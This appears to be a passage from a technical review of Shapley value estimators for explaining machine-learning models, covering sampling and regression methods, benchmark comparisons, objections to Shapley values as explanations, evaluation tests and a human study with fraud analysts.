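Muschalik and colleagues found that no estimator was best across all of *shapiq*'s applications, and that regression-based estimators did worse when many players interacted. They compared the estimators at equal budgets and on identical coalition values, so the differences can't come from mismatched references.

Diminishing returns are another likely reason the ranking changes. In data valuation the players are training examples, and the first few examples usually improve a model much more than later ones. Suppose a model scores 12 with any one of three equally useful examples, 18 with any two and 21 with all three. Each example has a Shapley value of 7. Permutation sampling with the ordering 1, 2, 3 estimates the values as 12, 6 and 3, a mean squared error of 14. The estimates are wrong because examples that come earlier in the ordering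 get more credit.

An estimator can remove this error by stratifying, or sampling each coalition size separately and averaging over the sizes. For example, if a feature adds 12 to an empty set, 6 to a set of one and 3 to a set of two, the average is 7, and one sample at each size gives the exact answer. Stratifying helps much less if a feature's contribution depends on which other features are present rather than how many. For instance, high debts might lower a credit score only when income is low, and it is hard to tell from a coalition's size whether it includes income.

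The unit used to measure computation can also change how estimators rank. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2024) criticises the common practice of judging estimators by how many marginal contributions they evaluate. With 20 features, 50 random orderings yield 1,000 marginal contributions from 1,050 coalition values, while an estimator that computes 1,000 marginal contributions separately needs up to 2,000 values. Some estimators don't compute marginal contributions at all, so the measure doesn't apply to them.

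These estimators use the fact that a feature's Shapley value is the average value of coalitions that include the feature minus the average value of coalitions that don't, with the usual Shapley weights in both averages. For feature 1 in the three-feature game, the averages are 10 and 2.5, so its Shapley value is 7.5. Every coalition either includes a given feature or lacks it, so a single coalition value improves the estimates for all the features.

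In *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025) built SVBench, a framework for developing and evaluating Shapley applications across data-analysis tasks. They also examined conflicts between the goals of these applications, such as between speed and accuracy. Privacy also conflicts with accuracy, because adding noise to protect people's data makes the attributions less accurate.

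### Errors in the conditional game

For conditional Shapley values, the choice of estimator may matter less than the quality of the coalition values it uses. In *A comparative study of methods for estimating model-agnostic Shapley value explanations*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2024) developed and extended methods for estimating these values, which are conditional expectations. They compared the methods in simulations, where researchers can work out the correct answer because they choose the data's distribution.

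A small example shows why these expectations matter. Let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, and let the input be (2, 2). Knowing that $x_2 = 2$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ to 1, so the coalition values are $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(1)=2$, $v(2)=1$ and $v(1,2)=2$, and the Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5). A method that assumes the features are independent sets $v(2)$ to 0 and gets (2, 0). It has already evaluated every coalition, so a larger budget can't help. Estimating the correlation as 0.4 would bring it much closer, to (1.6, 0.4).

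Olsen and colleagues found that parametric methods, which assume a particular family of distributions, were generally the most accurate when the data came close to fitting that family. When the distribution was unknown, they recommended generative models or regressions similar in form to the model being explained. The regression methods were often slow to train but quick to produce explanations. Monte Carlo methods, which fill in the absent features many times and average the model's outputs, were often quick to train but slow to produce explanations. The fastest method therefore depends on how many explanations are needed, as it does for amortized explainers.

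Researchers know the true conditional distribution only in simulations, but relying on simulations is also a weakness of this design. A method that assumes normally distributed data will do very well on simulated normal data, but real incomes and debts are seldom normally distributed. On real data, researchers can still compare how well methods predict the model's output from only the features that are present, though this doesn't directly measure the error in the Shapley values.

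The 2026 paper on tabular foundation models, discussed earlier, tries to reduce the training time by using networks pretrained on many other datasets, which can make predictions on a new dataset without the usual training. This could remove much of the set-up time that Olsen and colleagues found for regression methods, but each prediction may take longer than one from a small regression.

### Choosing coalitions by leverage

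In the other line of work, researchers take the coalition values as given and try to learn more from each one. Much of this work starts from KernelSHAP, which introduces avoidable noise both in how it chooses coalitions and in how it weights them.

KernelSHAP samples very small and very large coalitions most often. With 20 features, about 30% of its draws come from the 40 coalitions that contain either one feature or 19, while only 2.8% come from the 184,756 coalitions that contain ten. In a sample of 1,000, about 148 draws would come from the 20 single-feature coalitions, so most of those draws would be repeats.

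The draws also affect the regression unequally. KernelSHAP gives every draw the same weight in the regression, but a coalition with $s$ of $d$ features has leverage proportional to $s(d-s)$. Leverage measures how strongly a data point can pull the fitted line or surface towards itself. With 20 features, $s(d-s)$ is 100 for a coalition of ten and 19 for a coalition of one. Middle-sized coalitions are rare in the sample but can have over five times the influence of single-feature ones, so the result depends heavily on which of them are drawn.

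LeverageSHAP samples in proportion to leverage instead. In the full regression, the leverage of a coalition of size $s$ is

$$\ell_S = \frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}}$$

There are $\binom{d}{s}$ coalitions of that size, so their leverages sum to 1 for every size from 1 to $d-1$. Sampling by leverage therefore means choosing a size uniformly at random and then a coalition of that size. With 20 features, each size gets about 5.3% of the draws. The regression then weights each draw by $1/(s(d-s))$, which exactly offsets the difference in influence, so no single draw can dominate.

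The model fitted to the coalitions is still linear, however carefully they are chosen. In the results reported earlier, *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* found errors at least six times lower than LeverageSHAP's after adding interactions to the regression. In those games, therefore, much more of LeverageSHAP's error came from the simplicity of the linear model than from any remaining inefficiency in the sampling.

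### Fixing the weights

KernelSHAP's weights are noisy because a coalition drawn three times counts three times as much as one drawn once. This makes no sense for a deterministic model, since the second and third draws return the same value as the first.

The three-feature game has six coalitions to sample besides the empty and full ones, and all six should have the same weight. Suppose the sampler draws the coalition containing only feature 1 twice and each of the others once. The sample includes every value in the game, but the regression returns (7.125, 6.1875, 1.6875) instead of (7.5, 6, 1.5). The attribution for feature 1 is too low because that feature is worth only 6 by itself, and the regression counts this value twice.

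A modified KernelSHAP replaces the counts with fixed weights. It keeps one copy of each coalition and divides its theoretical weight by the probability that it appears in the sample at least once. In the example, the six coalitions then have equal weights and the regression returns the exact Shapley values. The change requires no additional coalition values and almost no extra time, so it should improve accuracy both at a given budget and at a given running time. The benefit is largest when repeats are common, as they are among KernelSHAP's smallest and largest coalitions. Even when there are no repeats and every count is 1, the fixed weights can differ from the counts because some coalitions were more likely to appear than others.

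### Correcting a fitted model by sampling

In *Estimating Shapley Values for Explainable AI via Richer Model Approximations*, Witter, Liu and Musco examine the effect of replacing KernelSHAP's linear model with a more flexible one. KernelSHAP is exact when it uses all $2^d$ coalitions, even if its linear function fits the game badly.

A flexible model has no such guarantee. A set of boosted decision trees may predict coalition values much more closely than a linear function does, but its Shapley values are only certain to be right if it predicts every value exactly. Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo deals with this by sampling the errors that the fitted model leaves behind. If $g$ is the fitted model, the linearity axiom gives

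$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v-g)$$

The estimator computes the first term exactly from the fitted model and estimates the second by sampling. When $g$ is close to $v$, the second game has values near zero and little variance, so a few samples are enough.

RegressionMSR is one estimator of this kind. MSR stands for maximum sample reuse, the approach described above in which each coalition value contributes to every feature's estimate. *ConfoundingSHAP* uses RegressionMSR for its main experiments, and sorts estimators into MSR methods, regressions such as KernelSHAP, and hybrids that combine the two. The examples it gives of each type converge to the exact Shapley values as the budget approaches the total number of coalitions. This convergence doesn't help in choosing between them, because a budget that large is enough to evaluate every coalition and compute the exact values directly.

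The three-feature game shows why MSR benefits so much from a fitted model. Suppose MSR estimates feature 1's Shapley value from one random coalition that includes it and one that doesn't. The difference between the two coalitions' values has a variance of 24.25, compared with 2.25 for a single marginal contribution. The marginal contribution varies less because feature 1 always adds between 6 and 9, while coalition values range from 0 to 15.

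Now let $g$ be a linear function with coefficients (7, 6, 2), which is close to the correct answer but wrong for features 1 and 3. Subtracting it from the game leaves these values:

| Coalition | Value of $v$ | Value of $g$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1, 2 | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| 1, 3 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| 2, 3 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
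| 1, 2, 3 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

In the last column, coalitions with feature 1 average −1 and those without it average −1.5. The correction is therefore +0.5, which raises the attribution from 7 to the exact value of 7.5. The variance of the correction from one pair of coalitions is 2.25, less than a tenth of what it was without the fitted model.

The previous section showed that permutation sampling gains nothing from a network's attributions, because they cancel out. The same happens with any linear $g$, since a feature's contribution to $g$ is the same in every ordering. MSR benefits from a linear $g$ because it averages coalition values rather than marginal contributions. A $g$ that includes interactions can also help permutation sampling.

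Fitting and correcting a model with the same coalitions can introduce bias. Boosted trees can fit a sample almost perfectly, which brings the differences in the last column close to zero for the sampled coalitions but not for the rest. The correction then changes almost nothing, and the fitted model's errors remain in the attributions. A safer approach is to split the coalitions in half, fit the model to one half and correct it with the other, then swap the halves and average the results. However, each model then learns from only half of the budget, and the estimator has to fit two models.

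### A 2026 comparison that divides up the running time

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) introduces EASE, an estimator that fits a surrogate and updates the probabilities with which it samples coalitions. The paper measures error against the number of coalition values on six real games. In two games, the players are the states that the training data came from, and a coalition's value depends on a model trained only on data from the states in that coalition. The other four divide predictions among features.

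Changing the sampling probabilities can reduce the variance further. Suppose an estimator computes only one of four terms, 1, 1, 1 and 9, to estimate their sum. If it picks a term uniformly at random and multiplies it by four, the estimate is 4 with probability 3/4 and 36 with probability 1/4. If it picks the 9 with probability 9/12 and each 1 with probability 1/12, then divides the term by its probability, the estimate is always 12, the correct sum. In practice the terms aren't known in advance, but a surrogate can suggest which coalitions are likely to matter most. Shapley estimators also reduce variance less than in this example, because they have to use the same probabilities for every feature.

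The two data-valuation games have 50 players each, too many for exact computation, so the reference values come from a separate run of another estimator, OFA, with 4,000 evaluations per player, or 200,000 in total. Noise in this reference could understate EASE's advantage if EASE is much more efficient than OFA. Suppose EASE needed a quarter as many evaluations as OFA for the same error. EASE after 20,000 evaluations would then be as accurate as OFA after 80,000. At 20,000 evaluations each, the noise would add 40% to EASE's measured error but only 10% to OFA's.

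The paper also tests EASE on sums of unanimity games with 40 players, for which the exact answers are known. It summarises each method's error curve by the area beneath it, but two very different curves can have similar areas. For example, if one method's errors at four successive budgets are 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and another's are 0.60, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, both sets add up to 0.75. The second method's error is a fifth of the first's at the largest budget but 1.5 times the first's at the smallest. The plots for the six real games show errors at 20 budgets, so readers can see where the curves cross.

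Running times are available for three of the benchmarks. They separate the time spent evaluating coalitions from the time spent choosing coalitions, fitting surrogates, updating the probabilities and calculating the final estimate. Evaluating coalitions took most of the time in all three, so comparing methods at equal budgets is reasonable for these games. This result wouldn't apply to a very fast model, such as the tree ensemble in *PolySHAP*.

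### Large language models

Evaluating a coalition for a large language model can take seconds, so the number of coalitions determines almost all of the running time. For example, estimating how much each of 20 sentences in a prompt contributed to the probability of a particular answer takes about 67 minutes with 2,000 coalitions at two seconds each. An estimator that reached the same accuracy with half the coalitions would save over half an hour.

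SamplingSHAP's speed advantage over KernelSHAP in the earlier text-classifier tests might therefore disappear if KernelSHAP spent most of its extra time on its regression. If it spent that time on the background texts instead, deleting absent sentences or replacing them with one fixed text would remove the difference, because each coalition would then need only one run of the classifier.

Many language models also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a researcher scores the generated text, two evaluations of the same coalition may give different scores. Repeated evaluations then add information, which an estimator loses if it stores only the first value. The fixed weights described above also lose some of their advantage, because a coalition evaluated three times has a more reliable average than one evaluated once. Scoring the probability of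 a fixed answer avoids most of this noise, if the model's operator makes those probabilities available.

Having many features also causes problems. A 1,000-word prompt has 1,000 features if each word counts separately, so 2,000 coalitions provide only two per feature. KernelSHAP failed badly at that ratio on the Burgers equation. Grouping words into sentences makes the problem manageable, but it defines a different cooperative game, so the results can't be compared with word-level attributions.

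### Where the rankings agree and clash

The comparisons agree most clearly that modelling interactions helps. Results from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* and *shapiq* both suggest that KernelSHAP is limited mainly by its linear fit when there are enough coalitions to fit a richer model.

Which of KernelSHAP and RegressionMSR is more accurate varies even within a single study. In Stiller and colleagues' tests on the Burgers equation, KernelSHAP was more accurate with 64 grid cells and RegressionMSR with 1,024. The first test allowed 16 coalitions per feature and the second only two, which probably explains much of the reversal. Neither method was usable with two coalitions per feature, because even RegressionMSR had a larger error than an explanation that assigns zero to every cell.

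| Comparison | How it measures cost | Result for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gupte and Paparrizos | Speed | Methods for one model type beat general methods on speed and accuracy |
| Muschalik and colleagues | Coalition budget only | The best estimator depends on the application |
| Olsen and colleagues | Training time and explanation time | Regression is slow to train and quick afterwards; Monte Carlo is the reverse |
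| Mohammadi and colleagues, on text classifiers | Running time and number of samples | KernelSHAP is usually better at equal samples, SamplingSHAP probably at equal time |
| Stiller and colleagues | Running time and budget | KernelSHAP beats RegressionMSR on a small grid and loses on a large one |
| *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* | Coalition budget, with an assumed time per coalition | Adding interactions beats LeverageSHAP at an equal budget |
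| *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* | Running time at four assumed evaluation times | ProxySHAP's speed advantage over ProxySPEX shrinks as the model gets slower |
| *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* | Number of evaluations, with running time for three benchmarks | Evaluating coalitions takes most of the time, so equal budgets are a reasonable basis for ranking |

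## Is closeness to the Shapley value a fair test of an explanation?

A method's output can differ from a Shapley reference because of estimation error or because the method estimates a different quantity. More computation reduces only the estimation error. If KernelSHAP explains the marginal game and the reference gives that game's exact Shapley values, the whole distance is estimation error. For LIME, Integrated Gradients and conditional Shapley methods measured against the same reference, part of the distance comes from estimating a different quantity.

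In the earlier example of $f = (x_1+x_2)^3$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), the baseline Shapley values are (170, 46) and Integrated Gradients converges to (180, 36). This is what a program returns if it approximates the integral at the midpoints of equal steps:

| Steps | Output | Mean squared error against its own target | Mean squared distance from the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
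| 2 | (168.75, 33.75) | 65.8 | 75.8 |
| 4 | (177.19, 35.44) | 4.1 | 81.6 |
| Exact integral | (180, 36) | 0 | 100 |

The output moves away from the Shapley values as it becomes more accurate. Two steps would score best on a benchmark that used only the last column.

LIME fits a linear model to the explained model's outputs on altered copies of the input, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. According to Sarpong and Commey, LIME's coefficients equal the Shapley values only if it uses KernelSHAP's weights and no regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients). In a game worth 12 if all three features are present and 0 otherwise, each Shapley value is 4. A linear regression on all eight coalitions gives each feature 3 if the weights are equal, and 5.33 if the weight doubles with each additional feature. Both regressions use every coalition, so neither result contains sampling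 error.

A further difficulty is that conditional Shapley methods must estimate the coalition values from data. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, divide the resulting errors into observation bias, caused by too little data, and structural bias, caused by unrealistic assumptions. Their example of observation bias is the model $10x_2$, with two independent features and 100 rows of data. Only the row being explained has $x_1 = 5$, so averaging over matching rows makes $x_1$ look perfectly informative. As a result, $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 5 each instead of 0 and 10.

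Zhao and colleagues' example of structural bias shows how the choice of target decides what counts as an error. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same price in two currencies, with $x_1 = 2x_2$. The models $10x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 19x_2$ then agree on every real input. For the input (2, 1), a method that assumes independent features returns (20, 1) for the first model and (2, 19) for the second. Zhao and colleagues count both answers as wrong because their target is the conditional game, in which each feature gets 10.5. But both answers are right for a programmer who wants to know which column the model weights more heavily.

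Researchers can still use Shapley values as a reference when comparing methods from different families. For example, they can report how close Integrated Gradients comes to the baseline Shapley values in a given time, which helps readers who want a quick substitute. That result doesn't show that Integrated Gradients is less accurate than KernelSHAP, because the two methods estimate different quantities. To compare their accuracy, a researcher should check each method's output against a much longer run that estimates the same quantity, or test both methods on a task that favours neither quantity.

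### A checklist that leaves out running time

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any study using feature attributions should report. They illustrate the items with TreeSHAP on a credit-risk model:

| Item | What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the output being explained | Boosted trees; probability of default |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing before display | 14 columns |
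| R3 | The baseline or reference distribution | 1,000 training rows |
| R4 | The value function, or how the method alters inputs | Marginal |
| R5 | The path or the strategy for choosing coalitions | TreeSHAP's exact algorithm |
| R6 | Which axioms hold and which don't | The Shapley axioms and some others |
| R7 | Approximation error, budget, random seeds and uncertainty | Exact; no sampling error |
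| R8 | Whether attributions change after randomising the model's weights or training labels | They change when the weights are random |
| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability | Faithfulness only |
| R10 | Known weaknesses that apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated |

None of the ten items includes running time, in the summary table or the full text. The closest is R7, which covers the number of samples, integration steps or passes through the network. In the checklist's second example, Integrated Gradients explains an image classifier with 200 steps, with an error below 1% of a 2,000-step reference. A reader can work out that this takes 200 forward and backward passes, but not how long a user waits. Anyone using the checklist to compare speed should add the computational measures recommended earlier.

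R7 also needs a measure of rounding error. On the forests of depth 100, the sum of TreeSHAP's attributions differed from the correct total by up to $10^9$, yet the entry "Exact; no sampling error" would still have been true.

The paper also has a four-step procedure for two methods that disagree about a prediction:

1. Check that both explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
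2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a reference with a larger budget.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three steps reveal no difference that could explain it.

Such disagreements are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks.

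The second step can settle a dispute without further computation. For the model $x_1x_2$ and the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients returns (0.5, 0.5) with baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with baseline (1, 0). The second baseline already has the first feature at its final value, so only the second feature changes. Both results are correct, and the difference comes from the choice of baseline rather than from the model. The reference values and error measures described earlier become useful in the third step. Under this procedure, a difference between KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients never counts as a real disagreement, because the two methods have different targets.

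### Objections to the target itself

Even a perfect estimate of the Shapley values may be a poor explanation, because the axioms don't determine which game to use. Sundararajan and Najmi propose the baseline game. They prove that baseline Shapley values are the only attributions that have the correct total, are linear and symmetric, give zero to features the model ignores, and meet two further conditions. The first is that changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't affect the attributions. The second is that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature doesn't lower its attribution.

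Replacing the last condition with a different one singles out Integrated Gradients instead. The new condition requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. This is why Integrated Gradients divides 216 into 180 and 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs. The axioms therefore narrow the choice of method, but the result depends on which axioms we choose.

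Being able to choose the baseline can also be useful. A bank that refuses a loan can use a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets an attribution of zero and the explanation covers only things she can change. Having many possible games matters little when comparing estimators, as long as everyone uses the same game. It is a much more serious problem for anyone who presents one set of Shapley values as the only possible explanation.

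Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that Shapley-value-based explanations have mathematical properties people may not expect and fail to meet established accounts of what people want from an explanation. They advise against using these explanations except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

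One concern is that the baseline and marginal games run the model on inputs that could never occur. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and the model returns 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). For (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur, it returns 100 and 0. With baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values for (1, 1) are 50.5 and −49.5. They add up to 1, as they should, but they mostly reflect the model's output for the impossible input (1, 0).

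People can exploit this weakness to hide discrimination. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who showed how to build a model that discriminates on real records but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create. The explanations then show no sign of discrimination. Sampling more coalitions with KernelSHAP wouldn't expose it, because the additional inputs would be just as artificial.

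The usual remedy is the conditional game, which gives 0.25 to each feature in the example with the hidden output of 100. But as described earlier, it is harder to compute and can give credit to features that the model does not use. Someone testing how a program handles corrupted records might also prefer the baseline game, because strange inputs are what they want to know about.

A third objection comes from logic. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, where dropping any member would remove the guarantee. They show that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a non-zero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof to Boolean functions (whose inputs and outputs are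 all 0 or 1) with any number of variables.

A model with four binary features is enough to show the problem. It returns 1 for (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and 0 for the other 14 inputs. We explain the input (1, 1, 1, 1) and treat absent features as equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Feature | Irreducible sets that include it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | 0 |
| 2 | {1, 2} and {2, 3} | −0.208 |
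| 3 | {2, 3} | 0 |
| 4 | None | 0.083 |

Feature 4 gets credit because knowing that it is 1 doubles the probability that the output is 1, from 1/8 to 1/4. Features 1 and 3 get zero because their positive and negative contributions cancel.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) replies that both answers are valid. Shapley values give a feature's average importance over many variations of the input, while an irreducible set shows what is enough to fix the prediction for this input alone. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but readers may still mistake one answer for the other. A refused applicant who sees a zero beside her income may reasonably think that her income played no part. The proofs establish that such functions exist, but not how often a trained credit model behaves like one.

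Finally, according to Sarpong and Commey's summary, Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that no attribution method can combine linearity, the correct total and a form of faithfulness to the model. Two one-feature models, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, show how the correct total can conflict with what a user wants to know. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so the feature must get an attribution of 1 in both. But increasing the input to 1.01 raises $f$ to 1.01 and lowers $g$ to about 0.99. An applicant who increased the feature because its attribution was positive would therefore lower the output of $g$.

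Sarpong and Commey respond that choosing a method means choosing which properties to keep. For a question as specific as this one, it is also simpler to run the model once more at 1.01, which gives the answer at least as quickly and accurately as any Shapley estimator could.

### Deletion tests and planted features

Several tests of an explanation don't require comparing it to Shapley values. Researchers should report the time these tests take separately from the time needed to produce the explanation.

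Deletion tests remove features one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and record how quickly the output falls. Insertion tests add features in the same order and record how quickly it rises. In the three-feature game, deleting features in the correct order takes the output from 15 to 6, then 0 and 0. The estimate (6.5, 6.9, 1.6), which wrongly puts feature 2 first, gives the same sequence. An insertion test detects the mistake, because the output rises to 3, 12 and 15 instead of 6, 12 and 15. Both tests use only the order of the features, so (10.5, 9, 4.5) gets a perfect score even though it has the largest mean squared error in the earlier table.

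These tests also require a rule for filling in deleted features, so they can favour methods that use the same rule. If the altered inputs are unrealistic, the model's output may fall because they are unlike its training data, whether or not the deleted feature mattered. A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) is designed to avoid this. It removes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss after removing random features. However, ROAR can miss an important feature that has a close substitute. If a bank's model relies on income and the new model can use rent instead, accuracy may hardly change.

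A deletion curve takes one coalition value per removed feature, so with 20 features and 100 background rows, each explanation takes 2,000 model runs. ROAR takes much longer because it requires retraining. Testing five explainers at five levels of removal with three random seeds means training 75 models, and each explainer must first produce attributions for the whole training set. For 50,000 inputs, that takes 5.6 hours with a sampler that runs in 0.4 seconds per input, or 100 seconds plus training time with a trained explainer that runs in 0.002 seconds. A report should give the number of models trained, the training time per model and the time to produce the attributions.

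Infidelity, another common measure, compares the change in output after altering an input with the change that the attributions predict. The score depends on which alterations the researcher chooses. If the researcher deletes sets of features using KernelSHAP's weights, and every method's attributions add up to the correct total, then the Shapley values get the best possible score and infidelity becomes another measure of closeness to them.

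Researchers can also test whether an explainer finds a feature that the model is known to rely on. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, in which researchers insert a word that gives away the label into the training data, confirm that the trained model has learned to use it, and check whether each explainer ranks it near the top. Human annotations can't serve the same purpose, because a model may reach the right label for reasons that no annotator would mark.

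A planted word is probably easier to find than most things a model learns. An explainer that always finds one strong clue may do badly when 15 weak ones matter together. Differences in what the methods estimate also matter again if the planted feature is correlated with others. A conditional method would share the credit among them and score lower, even though it had correctly estimated its own target. Most of the computing time goes into building the dataset and training the altered model, which researchers do once for all the explainers. They should report that time separately and then give each explainer's latency as usual.

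### Did accurate attributions help fraud analysts?

Human studies measure whether explanations help people do their work. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on financial and medical risk. The 37 participants included professional fraud analysts. For each case, they saw a model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of attributions and a list of reasons. Some reviews included no explanation, as a baseline. Participants decided whether the case was risky, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

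The study compared eight definitions of the Shapley value, each with a different rule for absent features. An amortized explainer produced the attributions for all eight, so differences in software or waiting time couldn't affect the results. The researchers checked the explainer against long runs of KernelSHAP, with a separate reference for each definition. Top-1 recall below is the proportion of cases in which the explainer and KernelSHAP agreed on the most important feature. The other columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. Confidence and correct decisions are relative to having no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

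| Rule for absent features | Top-1 recall | Clarity | Confidence | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zeros baseline | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Background rows with particular model outputs | 0.90 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Uniform random values | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Average baseline | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Each absent feature drawn separately | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
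| Marginal | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Conditional | 0.63 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual (altered inputs with a different outcome) | 0.53 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |

No definition reliably improved the participants' decisions, but three of them (the average baseline, conditional and counterfactual versions) made people substantially more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage automation bias, in which people trust a system more than its performance justifies.

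Common measures of explanation quality didn't predict what people found useful either. The researchers tested properties such as faithfulness in deletion tests and sparsity (how much of the attribution goes to a few features). None was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

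The study doesn't establish whether mathematical accuracy makes explanations more useful. It uses error against KernelSHAP to check the explainer, and its main results don't report whether smaller errors helped participants. In the table, the three definitions with the highest recall had the lowest clarity ratings, and the rank correlation between recall and clarity across all eight is about −0.85. This doesn't show that accuracy made explanations less clear, because each definition explains a different game and some games are harder to estimate than others, so the definitions themselves could account for the pattern. A direct test would show analysts the same Shapley values with different amounts of estimation error.

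The estimates for correct decisions are also imprecise. For the version that draws each absent feature separately, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If participants made the right decision 80% of the time without an explanation, that interval would correspond to a rate between about 77% and 87% with one. The study could easily have missed a benefit of a few percentage points.

Researchers should report the number of participants and reviews in a human study, the time per review, and any payment or training. Time per review also matters when comparing explainers. The all-zeros baseline made the median review 16% longer than with no explanation, which is about 19 seconds on a two-minute review. Cutting an explainer's latency from 400 ms to 2 ms would save only less than half a second.
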